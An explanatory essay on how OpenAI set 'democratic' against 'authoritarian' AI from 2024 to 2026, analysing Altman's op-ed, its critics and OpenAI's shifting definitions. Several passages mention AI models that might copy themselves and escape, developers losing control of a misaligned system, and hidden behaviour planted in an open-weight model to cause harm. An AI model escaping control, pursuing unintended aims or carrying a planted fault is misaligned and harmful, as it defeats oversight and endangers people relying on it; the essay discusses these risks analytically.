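# OpenAI's contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI, 2024 to 2026

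## What did OpenAI say about rivals and races before mid-2024?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, founded it in 2015 with Elon Musk and others as a non-profit research laboratory, and in 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money for large AI systems. Since July 2024 the company has presented AI development as a contest between a "democratic" AI led by the United States and an "authoritarian" AI led by China. It had also discussed rivals and races in earlier years, but mostly different ones.

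OpenAI's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its April 2018 Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but no longer is. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

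### Computing power and the chip controls

Developers train a frontier model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Training takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to users takes more. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that few companies would be able to train true frontier models "just because of the resources required", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing. He added that OpenAI was so short of GPUs that it would be happier if people used its products less.

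Chip supply is also concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. A government with influence over these firms can affect who is able to build frontier models.

The US government began to use that influence on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued rules requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips. The Bureau would normally refuse these licences. The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the usual choices for training large models, exceeded both. The rules also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so manufacturers abroad could not simply fill the gap. They also restricted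 sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from helping the most advanced Chinese chip factories without permission. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, and in October 2023 the Bureau rewrote its limits to cover those as well.

The Bureau justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. A few weeks before the controls appeared, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, whereas it had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. A US lead in computing power was therefore government policy well before OpenAI began to emphasise a US lead.

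### The promise to stop competing

The Charter is OpenAI's statement of how it will pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stretch of work towards AGI could become "a competitive race" that left developers too little time to make their systems safe. The reasoning is presumably that when several developers are close to AGI and to one another, each has a reason to cut its testing short because pausing may lose it the lead, and that this pressure falls if one of them drops out.

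OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise, as a commitment to help other organisations advance safety "instead of racing with them". OpenAI's restated principles of April 2026 omit it.

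The clause left a large gap because OpenAI did not explain who would judge whether a project was value-aligned, or what it would do if the leading project was not. A company convinced that no laboratory under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party could ever pass the test could race against one without breaking the promise. So the Charter does not strictly contradict what OpenAI said later. But it names no country, and its test concerns a project's behavior and values, not its location.

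OpenAI's 2018 Charter also contains an early form of the argument that safety depends on who is ahead, with OpenAI itself as the party that needed to be ahead. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

At the start, OpenAI had another American company in mind as its rival. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it therefore seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same message, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's later plans to restructure itself, reproduces the message. From 2024 onwards, OpenAI again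 argued that someone will build AI and so the right people should build it first, but it had a different rival in mind.

OpenAI did mention national competition even then. Nine days after the Charter appeared, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a U.S. House subcommittee that success in ethics, workforce issues and the measurement of AI progress would help the United States remain "a globally competitive place to invent and apply AI" (Clark, 2018). The remark was mild and unsurprising from a witness before Congress.

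### Licences and an inspectorate

Altman first appeared before Congress on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He asked for regulation. Hendrix records that when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were in charge, Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. The agency would also set safety tests that a model had to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit the results.

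Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall. Altman replied that the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that went into a model, though the threshold would have to change as methods became more efficient. He preferred a line based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or help create novel biological agents. He did not think the models of 2023 needed such a regime, but he wanted it in place for the approach to AGI.

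Altman (2023) took the same position in *Questions for the Record*, the written answers he sent to the senators on 22 June. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and compared such licences with those in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as the other laboratories at the frontier of safety testing. All three are American-owned, though Google DeepMind is based in London.

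Six days after the hearing, Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wrote that superintelligence would need "special treatment and coordination", and suggested two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year.

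They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The AI agency would cover every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers deployed their systems. Tracking chip and energy use might make the scheme enforceable. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of it, and individual countries could follow. Projects below the threshold would not face licences or audits.

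A cap on yearly growth in AI capability works only if every leading developer accepts it, wherever it is based. "Governance of superintelligence" did not discuss how to bring China in or whether it would agree, and it did not present any country as an adversary. It attributed the pressure to build superintelligence to the great benefits, rapidly falling costs and fast-growing number of builders. For those reasons, it argued, stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

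None of this proves that OpenAI was indifferent to its own advantage at the time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and also favoured an agency, warned the senators that heavy rules could keep out small companies and leave only big ones able to comply. Altman had just raised a similar concern and said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

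### China in the 2023 record

Before 2024, OpenAI was already talking about competition with China as well as cooperation. The official record of the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Oversight of A.I.*, published in 2024, includes two examples. In his opening statement, Altman said it was essential to develop powerful AI with democratic values in mind, "and this means that U.S. leadership is critical". When Senator Peter Welch later asked what dangers a new AI agency might bring, Altman said one danger was that it could slow American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress".

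The written testimony leans the same way, in softer words. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) committed OpenAI to working with policymakers to maintain US leadership in key areas of AI, and hoped for measures that reduced risk while the country "stays in the lead on AI". The testimony does not name China, and in it Altman also asked for licensing on a global scale and for policymakers to consider intergovernmental oversight.

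The senators emphasized foreign rivals more than Altman did. Christopher Coons came closest to OpenAI's later language. He said the Chinese were insisting that AI reinforce the core values of the Communist Party, and he asked the IBM witness how to promote AI that strengthened open societies and democracy. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, warned against a pause in development because adversaries were moving ahead, and Cory Booker called AI development a race. Altman also opposed a six-month pause, but the reason he gave was that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed delay.

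All the elements of the contrast were present in May 2023, and OpenAI did not invent it on its own. But they were a much smaller part of Altman's case then. He treated China's progress as a side effect to watch for while designing the agency he wanted Congress to create. When Lindsey Graham said no world body would work without dealing with China, Altman replied that there had to be some set of standards or controls with global effect. Welch preferred American rules first and international talks later, and Altman told him there was "a way to do both".

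Asked how an international authority could have any force, Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent, then pointed to the small number of competitive GPUs and the power the United States had over companies in the chip supply chain. This gave Washington a way to set standards that, he said, other countries "would need to collaborate with". Export controls used the same power to hold China back. Altman proposed using it to bring other countries into a common system, though the two aims are compatible.

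The audience explains part of the variation. OpenAI mentioned US leadership to Congress in 2018 and 2023, but not in the Charter or the superintelligence post, which it wrote for a worldwide readership. When Altman next testified, in May 2025, the hearing was about winning the race against China. Fortune (2025) reported him stressing that ill-considered regulation must not slow the American effort, a danger he had mentioned to Welch but now gave more prominence.

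### The spring and summer of 2024

OpenAI's reputation on safety had suffered by then. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the "superalignment" team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at that point. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to products. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups.

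Other safety researchers had already left, including William Saunders, whom the Senate subcommittee would call as a witness that September (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). Journalists then reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their equity if they criticised the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. In June a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, called on AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without fear of retaliation.

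In the same weeks, OpenAI was drawing closer to the US security establishment. In June it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. That month it also told developers in China that it would block their access to its models from 9 July.

On 22 July Welch and four other senators, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Mark Warner and Angus King, wrote to Altman. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise of computing power for safety research, stop enforcing agreements that silenced former staff, and let the government test its next major model before release. Altman had not yet replied in public when the *Washington Post* published his op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?", on 25 July. He may well have written it before the letter arrived, so the dates do not show that the letter prompted it.

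## What did Sam Altman argue in "Who will control the future of AI?"

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, Altman gave two possible answers to the title's question. Either the United States and its allies would develop a global AI, spread its benefits and open access to it, or nations and movements "that don't share our values" would use AI to entrench and extend their power. He wrote that "there is no third option" and that it was time to choose.

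Altman aimed the piece, which is about a thousand words long, at Washington. The day before it appeared, he told Axios (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024) that he was grateful for some of what the White House and Congress were doing, but did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He said the democratic world, with a small "d", needed to win and had the opportunity to. He also wanted state governments to do more about data centres, power, water and manufacturing.

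Altman used the phrase "democratic AI" without defining it. From the context, he meant AI that the United States and like-minded countries lead in developing and share widely. OpenAI defined the term in other ways in later documents.

### A lead at risk

Altman wrote that the United States was ahead in AI development, but that its continued leadership was "far from guaranteed". He did not say how far ahead it was, or whether he was measuring capability, computing power or adoption. He warned that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up with and overtake the United States. He cited Vladimir Putin's statement that the country that wins the AI race will rule the world, and China's stated aim to be the global leader in AI by 2030.

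Both statements dated from 2017. Putin made his to Russian students that September, and added that nobody should want to see a monopoly on the technology. China's goal comes from a State Council plan, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes as aiming to make the country "a world leader", slightly milder than Altman's "the global leader". The statements are reasonable evidence that both governments wanted to be strong in AI, but not of how fast either was catching up in 2024.

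Altman then predicted that authoritarian governments would keep a close hold on the scientific, medical and educational benefits of AI to strengthen their own power. If they took the lead, he wrote, they would force American and other companies to hand over user data. They would also find new ways of spying on their own citizens and build cyberweapons to use against other countries. He used "will" throughout these predictions and gave no examples.

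Some of these harms depend more than others on having the lead in AI. Forcing foreign companies to share data probably requires a lead, because companies that needed the best AI might have to accept Beijing's terms if that AI were Chinese. Stronger cyberweapons also plausibly come with a lead. But a government can watch its own citizens with AI that is good enough for the job, even if another country's is better. So even a secure US lead would do little to prevent domestic surveillance, one of the abuses Altman named.

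### The four proposals

Altman called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries, and said the American public and technology sectors had to get "four big things right".

Altman first argued that American companies needed better cyberdefence and safer data centres to stop hackers stealing training data and model weights, the numbers a neural network learns during training. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights can run it without paying to train it, so a single theft could wipe out much of a lead. He expected AI to help with defence, because it lets analysts spot risks and respond to attacks faster, and he wanted government and industry to develop the defences together.

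Altman next turned to infrastructure, which he called "destiny". He argued that the early laying of fibre-optic and coaxial cable had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. He asked policymakers to work with companies to build far more data centres and power plants, which he said would also create jobs around the country. He also called for investment in the next generation of AI researchers, engineers and innovators. He gave no spending figure or deadline.

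Under "commercial diplomacy", Altman asked the US government to clarify how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules as other countries built up their own AI systems. He also wanted it to decide which chips, training data and code could be kept in data centres abroad, since some of the data and code might be too sensitive to leave the country. He did not say whether controls on China should be tighter or looser. The US lead in AI gave the country leverage, because others that wanted access to the technology had a reason to join the coalition.

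Altman also wanted developers in those countries to have open-source models. This is in tension with his aim of guarding weights against theft, since publishing a model gives its weights to everyone, including China. The two aims are compatible if companies release weaker models and keep their best ones secure, but he did not make that distinction. OpenAI itself was releasing few open models at the time. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* notes that the gpt-oss models of August 2025 were its first open-weight systems in years.

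The last proposal was for new ways to set worldwide norms for developing and deploying AI, with a focus on safety and a role for poorer countries. This would "require us to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue", Altman wrote. He offered three institutional models:

- An equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he had proposed in 2023 and now called "just one potential model".
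- A network of the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were setting up, together with an investment fund. Countries that committed themselves to "democratic AI protocols" could draw on the fund to expand their computing capacity.
- A body like the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. The US government set it up in 1998, and it later became independent.

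Altman's three proposed institutions would do very different jobs. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect laboratories. ICANN does no inspections. It keeps the internet's addressing system consistent, a narrower job than the mission of "maximizing access to the internet" that Altman attributed to it. The US government also had an oversight role in ICANN's work until 2016, so the precedent suggests a body that starts under American supervision and gains independence over many years. The fund is the most concrete of the three ideas because it gives countries a reason to follow the rules. It would bind the countries that took its money, but Altman did not say what would bind OpenAI.

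### The argument as premises and conclusion

Altman did not set out his reasoning formally, and he left the first step below unstated. A fair reconstruction is:

1. Whoever leads in AI will have great influence over how the rest of the world lives.
2. Either the United States and its allies will lead, or authoritarian governments will.
3. Authoritarian governments would use a lead to hoard benefits, spy, coerce companies and attack other countries.
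4. A US-led coalition would use a lead to spread the benefits of AI and make the world more democratic.
5. The United States leads now but could lose its lead, depending partly on what it does next.
6. The four proposals would protect the lead and build the coalition.

Therefore the United States should carry out the four proposals now.

The conclusion follows reasonably well from the premises, but Altman gives surprisingly little support for the fourth premise. He wrote that democratic AI was ahead because the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to research and build. That may explain how the country got ahead, but it does not show how the government or the leading companies would behave with a much larger advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence, argues that a race leaves too little time and transparency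 for political oversight. The winning system would then come out of an unaccountable process, and a US victory would probably not leave power distributed in a way that preserves liberal democracy.

Altman's best answer is his proposal to spread the technology through wide access, open-source models and a coalition with shared norms. These measures would dilute the power of whoever led in AI, but they depend on the leader choosing to keep sharing.

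### Was there really no third option?

Most of the urgency comes from the second premise, which Altman asserted without argument. OpenAI had described other options fourteen months earlier, when its leaders suggested a joint project of major governments or an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier AI capability. In February 2023, OpenAI had also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

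Some advocates of the joint project have since explicitly included China. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that both countries would do best to back the world's leading laboratory together, because an arms race has serious downsides even if winning brings large rewards. Anyone who accepts Altman's description of authoritarian governments will find this hard to accept, because his security proposal was meant to keep those governments from obtaining model weights, and a joint laboratory would presumably give China a share in them.

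A negotiated limit requires less trust, and the United States could still keep its lead. If both sides expand at the same capped rate, the ratio between them stays the same. China might refuse for that reason, since it would be agreeing to stay second. Each side would also need some way to check that the other was keeping to the cap.

An arrangement among several comparable powers contradicts the premise most directly, because nobody leads. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes such an arrangement, proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Under his plan, the United States and China would publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in their frontier training centres, and companies in several countries would be allowed to reach similar levels of capability. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's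 newly built computing power, through kill switches or by having the data centres built in third countries. The plan requires a great deal of two governments that distrust each other, but it describes a world different from either of Altman's two. He could reply that an authoritarian state with comparable AI would still use it against its own people.

The last alternative is a slowdown. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to build international means of deliberately slowing AI progress if the technology starts to escape human control. OpenAI has moved in this direction too. Its *AI policy window* (2026) asks governments for shared safety thresholds that would determine when development should slow or stop, and Altman proposed a US-led standards forum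 the same year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

A serious argument for Altman's side is that such deals will not hold. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a game in which only the winner gains supremacy but everyone shares the risk of extinction. Each state then races even when catastrophe is likely, because it regards certain defeat as worse. This reasoning depends on supremacy being a large enough prize, and a smaller prize would make a deal easier for both sides to accept. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and argues that cooperation, perhaps with some careful deterrence, would deliver most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk.

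Taken literally, "no third option" is false, because other options existed and OpenAI had proposed some of them. Altman may have meant that no other option was likely to work. That is a reasonable forecast about Washington and Beijing in 2024, but he gave no argument for it. His fourth proposal also fits poorly with the literal reading, because a worldwide system of norms that included China would be more than a victory for one side. The most charitable interpretation is that he wanted the United States to lead and then negotiate from strength. A lead would then be insurance in case talks failed, which is still a decent reason to protect model weights and build data centres, but a weaker claim than his closing one that history leaves only one choice.

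### What he left out about misalignment

Altman wanted to minimise the risks of AI, focus the new norms on safety, and connect the safety institutes. But every specific danger he described was an authoritarian government misusing AI that did what the government wanted. He did not mention misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend.

Altman knew the risk of losing control of AI well. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That month he also proposed safety tests to the Senate that covered models that might escape. "Who will control the future of AI?" omits this risk, which matters to its argument because one possible answer to the question is that nobody will. A US lead does not produce a democratic outcome if the leading American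 developer loses control of its system.

*The Manhattan Trap* uses this point to argue against racing at all. The race looks necessary if AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, but it also looks reckless, because the makers of an AI that powerful would have a high chance of losing control of it, with catastrophic results. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety campaigner, argues in *The Hopium Wars* that if the United States fights China in a race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". He was criticizing a similar plan for a coalition of democracies, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had endorsed. Neither argument applies to Altman's case for ordinary security and infrastructure, and both assume systems much stronger than those of 2024.

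Altman's column does not discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Newspaper columns are short, and safety institutes exist partly to test models for dangers of this kind. He was also writing about a choice, and nobody chooses to lose control. But he had room to mention jobs, coaxial cable and the history of ICANN, so lack of space probably does not fully explain the omission.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, compares the op-ed with 13 other texts by AI executives and investors. He labelled individual sentences for excessive trust in technology or resistance to it, then compared the weighted counts. The op-ed scored as moderately trusting, and Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age", from later in 2024, as extremely trusting. In 13 of the 14 texts, including the op-ed, the writer acknowledged risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured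 technology. The scores depend on one researcher's labelling, and he warns that two texts by the same author may differ because of their audiences.

### The first responses

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for binding safety rules, replied the same day with *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. The group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls, but called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware", a term for products that companies announce but never deliver. Green-Lowe wrote that Altman was asking for no immediate regulation, only for investments that would help his business, followed by vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. He wanted Congress to pass rules on bias, privacy and emerging safety problems rather than leave the matter to a company that had just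 been caught trying to intimidate its whistleblowers. The group repeated the charge that October in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024), saying the agenda had turned out to contain no concrete safety proposals.

The objection is largely right, because the op-ed omits the licences, safety tests and audits that Altman had asked Congress for in 2023. The strongest evidence against the objection is the op-ed's support for export controls and limits on what may be kept in foreign data centres, which are binding law, and for a fund that would reward countries for following common protocols. But those rules govern who gets the technology, and would not have stopped an American company from releasing an unsafe model at home.

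A week after the op-ed, Altman was more specific on X about OpenAI's own plans. He wrote that the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, early access to its next major model, and that it stood by its promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety. The institute announced the agreement, which was voluntary, at the end of August.

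Other critics looked at what OpenAI stood to gain. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to make the AI sector a "national champion". He also said that every emerging technology industry claims to be essential to American power and therefore to deserve subsidies. Altman could answer with his broadband example, in which cables that served private companies also served the country. Bade's remark is about Altman's motive, which doesn't determine whether his argument is correct.

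GZERO Media also reported two complaints from Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. She said Altman ignored the effect of AI's electricity use on the climate, and that he worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI but said nothing about those companies taking it from its creators. The New York Times was already suing OpenAI over the second issue. The op-ed doesn't answer either complaint well. Altman asked for power plants without saying what kind, and his point about foreign theft holds whether or not OpenAI had a right to the data.

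The outlet also found the timing interesting because Kamala Harris had just entered the presidential race, making the result much less certain. Altman told Axios that OpenAI would work with whoever won, and that the issue was more national than partisan.

Some readers agreed with Altman. Losey (2024), in *The Future of AI*, recommended the piece as important on his legal technology blog that December, and thought Altman was right that the world was at a crossroads. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, reported it for Fortune under a headline in which democratic AI would "defeat" its authoritarian rival, though Altman's own word was "prevail".

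## What does OpenAI mean by "democratic AI"?

Altman's op-ed left "democratic AI" undefined. OpenAI has defined it several times since, and the definitions do not fully agree. In the company's documents "democratic" has three senses, which OpenAI does not separate itself:

- **Origin:** who built the AI, and where. American AI counts as democratic and Chinese AI does not.
- **Use:** what people and governments do with the AI, and in particular whether a state uses it to control anyone.
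- **Rule-making:** who decides how companies may develop and deploy AI, and whether those people answer to the public.

### The grants of 2023

OpenAI's earliest project to use the word "democratic" was a grant scheme for setting rules for AI. In May 2023, nine days after Altman's Senate hearing, its non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange views, deliberate and decide in the open, and it gave no country a special role. One sample question was when an AI system should criticise public figures about whom people disagree.

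Nearly 1,000 teams applied. In January 2024 OpenAI reported that the ten winners had found that people's views changed often, and had struggled to reach people with little access to digital technology. It set up a "collective alignment" team to continue the work, and in August 2025 it surveyed about a thousand people on how its models should behave. But OpenAI had said at the start that the experiments would not bind it, at least for the time being, and public input has little place in its later policy papers.

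### The three principles

OpenAI first defined "democratic AI" on 13 January 2025, in the policy paper it calls its Economic Blueprint. In OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), the term stands for rules on AI that rest on "the democratic values the country has always stood for". The company named three:

- A free market, with free and fair competition that drives innovation.
- Freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, provided that they follow common-sense safety standards and answer for it when they don't.
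- Preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states.

The list doesn't mention elections, legislatures or courts. Its principles limit what a state may do to people and businesses, which makes them liberal more than democratic in the narrow sense of people choosing who governs them. Calling them democratic is defensible, since a government able to watch and punish all its opponents will probably not stay democratic for long. More strangely, the principle on amassing power restrains only governments. If a company amassed power through AI, only the principle of fair competition would restrain it.

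Two months later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, repeated the principles in a submission to the White House for its planned AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). He also wrote that people's freedom to benefit from AGI needed protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". His concerns included the AI bills before state legislatures, of which he counted 781 that year. Elected representatives write those bills, so they are democratic in the rule-making sense, regardless of their quality.

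On 7 May, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, its programme for building data centres with foreign governments. The announcement defined democratic AI as the development, use and deployment of AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles", and gave shortened versions of the three as examples (OpenAI, 2025). It left out the safety standards and the clause about threatening or coercing other states, perhaps for brevity. But the clause on coercion mattered most here, because Washington can put pressure on a country whose data centres depend on American chips and American approval.

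### From use to origin

The Blueprint shifts within a page from one sense of democratic AI, based on how the technology is used, to another, based on which country it comes from. Right after the three principles, which mostly concern use, OpenAI recommended exporting frontier models so that allies would build on US technology, "not technology funded by the Chinese Communist Party". In a later chapter, the stated aim is to ensure that AI around the world is based on American rather than Chinese technology.

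OpenAI predicted that the more the United States led AI development, the more widely people would deploy and trust AI, creating a "flywheel" of prosperity and appreciation for democratic values. This causal claim may be true, but OpenAI gave no evidence for it. Without that effect, building a model in California would not prevent a censor from using it.

The shift is clearest in Lehane's chapter on copyright. He argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost the fair use defence, the race would be over: "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI." Whether a company may train on novels without permission has little to do with state surveillance or coercion. Lehane's claim makes sense if democratic AI means American AI, or if, as Altman assumed in the op-ed, whoever leads in AI will decide how the rest of the world uses it.

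The May announcement narrowed the origin sense further, from a country to its government. OpenAI wrote that "partnering closely with the US government is the best way to advance democratic AI". It did not say whether this would hold no matter what a US government did with AI.

### "Democratic governance" in 2026

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was using "democratic" mainly to describe how rules for AI should be made. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June, holds that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. It uses democracy to mean representative government, with transparency, public accountability, independent oversight, the rule of law and the ability to correct course. OpenAI added that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide how fast AI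 advances. It also praised safety laws from California, New York and Illinois as models for Congress, whereas Lehane had complained about state bills. OpenAI still wanted federal law to override state rules on the same risks.

This is much closer to what most people mean by democracy, but it has two gaps. The first is that the developer would still decide whether to release the most capable models, although under the blueprint a federal body would test them and recommend safeguards. The second concerns people outside the United States. OpenAI considered the country particularly well placed to help shape global governance because it has classified intelligence, technical expertise and secure computers. Those are good reasons to think Washington could do the job competently, but they do not give a voter in Brazil or India any say in it, something OpenAI had at least tried to offer with its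 2023 grants.

OpenAI still uses the older meaning alongside the new one. In October it published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which again used "democratic" to refer to public rules and institutions. On 2 November OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, would join it to advise on national security and to support "the buildout of democratic AI", with a focus on US allies.

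### What would make AI democratic?

Before OpenAI took up this vocabulary, Elizabeth Seger, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues distinguished four goals that people mean by the phrase in *Democratising AI* (2023): letting more people use AI, help develop it, share its profits, and influence its governance. They noted that these goals can conflict. For example, releasing a model's weights lets more people use and develop it, but the public might vote against the release if given a say. OpenAI's principle of freedom for users and developers fits the first two goals, and its June 2026 blueprint fits the fourth. None of the four goals depends on which country built the model.

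People also disagree about how much say the public should have in AI. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) that involving more people in more decisions about AI would take a lot of resources, duplicate existing institutions and create new injustices. He preferred to make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic. That view supports OpenAI's move from citizen panels in 2023 to federal institutions in 2026, but how strongly depends on how open and accountable those institutions are.

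In the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. She objects that a handful of executives and officials are settling the most important questions in private, and that nobody elected Altman to decide which risks the world should accept.

### A Chinese model on a European server

Suppose a hospital in Lyon installs a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its own server. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The hospital gains another supplier, which is good for competition, though Lehane would reply that DeepSeek is "state-subsidized" and so competes unfairly. The hospital also has more freedom to direct the tool than a customer of a closed American model has, because it can retrain the model and the supplier can't withdraw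 it. The model is subject to European safety rules, which elected governments helped make.

Lehane raised two worries about government power. The first was that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand. That matters for people who use DeepSeek's own app, but not for the hospital, whose data never leaves Lyon. The second was that the Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. This risk does apply to the hospital, because a developer can train hidden behaviour into a model before anyone downloads it, and a government could use a planted fault in a hospital or a power grid to coerce another state. That is a good reason to test the model and keep it out of critical systems.

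So the model does fairly well on the three principles and fails only on origin. Lehane's proposed security rules for data centres in the most trusted countries included a ban on Chinese-made equipment "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks". Read narrowly, the ban would probably not cover the hospital's copy. If he meant all Chinese models, he was applying a test of origin that is not in the principles.

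### An American model under an unelected government

OpenAI has offered its models and data centres to unelected governments, including that of the United Arab Emirates. None of the three principles concerns how a government came to power. A monarchy with open markets that used ChatGPT only in clinics and schools could satisfy all of them. If its police used the same model to sort through dissidents' messages, the monarchy would break the principle on government power, even though the model is American.

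Somebody therefore has to check how countries use the AI. Lehane suggested that countries could earn the easiest access to American chips partly by "deploying AI systems in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens", and that data centres there could be barred from supporting the military or intelligence missions of "human rights violators". He did not say who would judge either matter. The US government is the natural candidate, and it would have to weigh a partner's record on rights against its value as an ally and a customer.

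In this programme, OpenAI promised each partner a customised ChatGPT that would be "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country". The wording adapts Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people, but refers to a country's needs instead. Where the people have no vote, their rulers will decide what those needs are.

OpenAI's best defence is that an autocracy will get AI from someone, and an American supplier can write limits into its terms and cut off a customer who breaks them, whereas a Chinese supplier might not care. That is a reasonable case for selling if the supplier can see what the customer is doing and would give up the revenue. But it shows at most that American supply does less harm than the alternative, not that it spreads democratic AI.

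### An American model in the Pentagon

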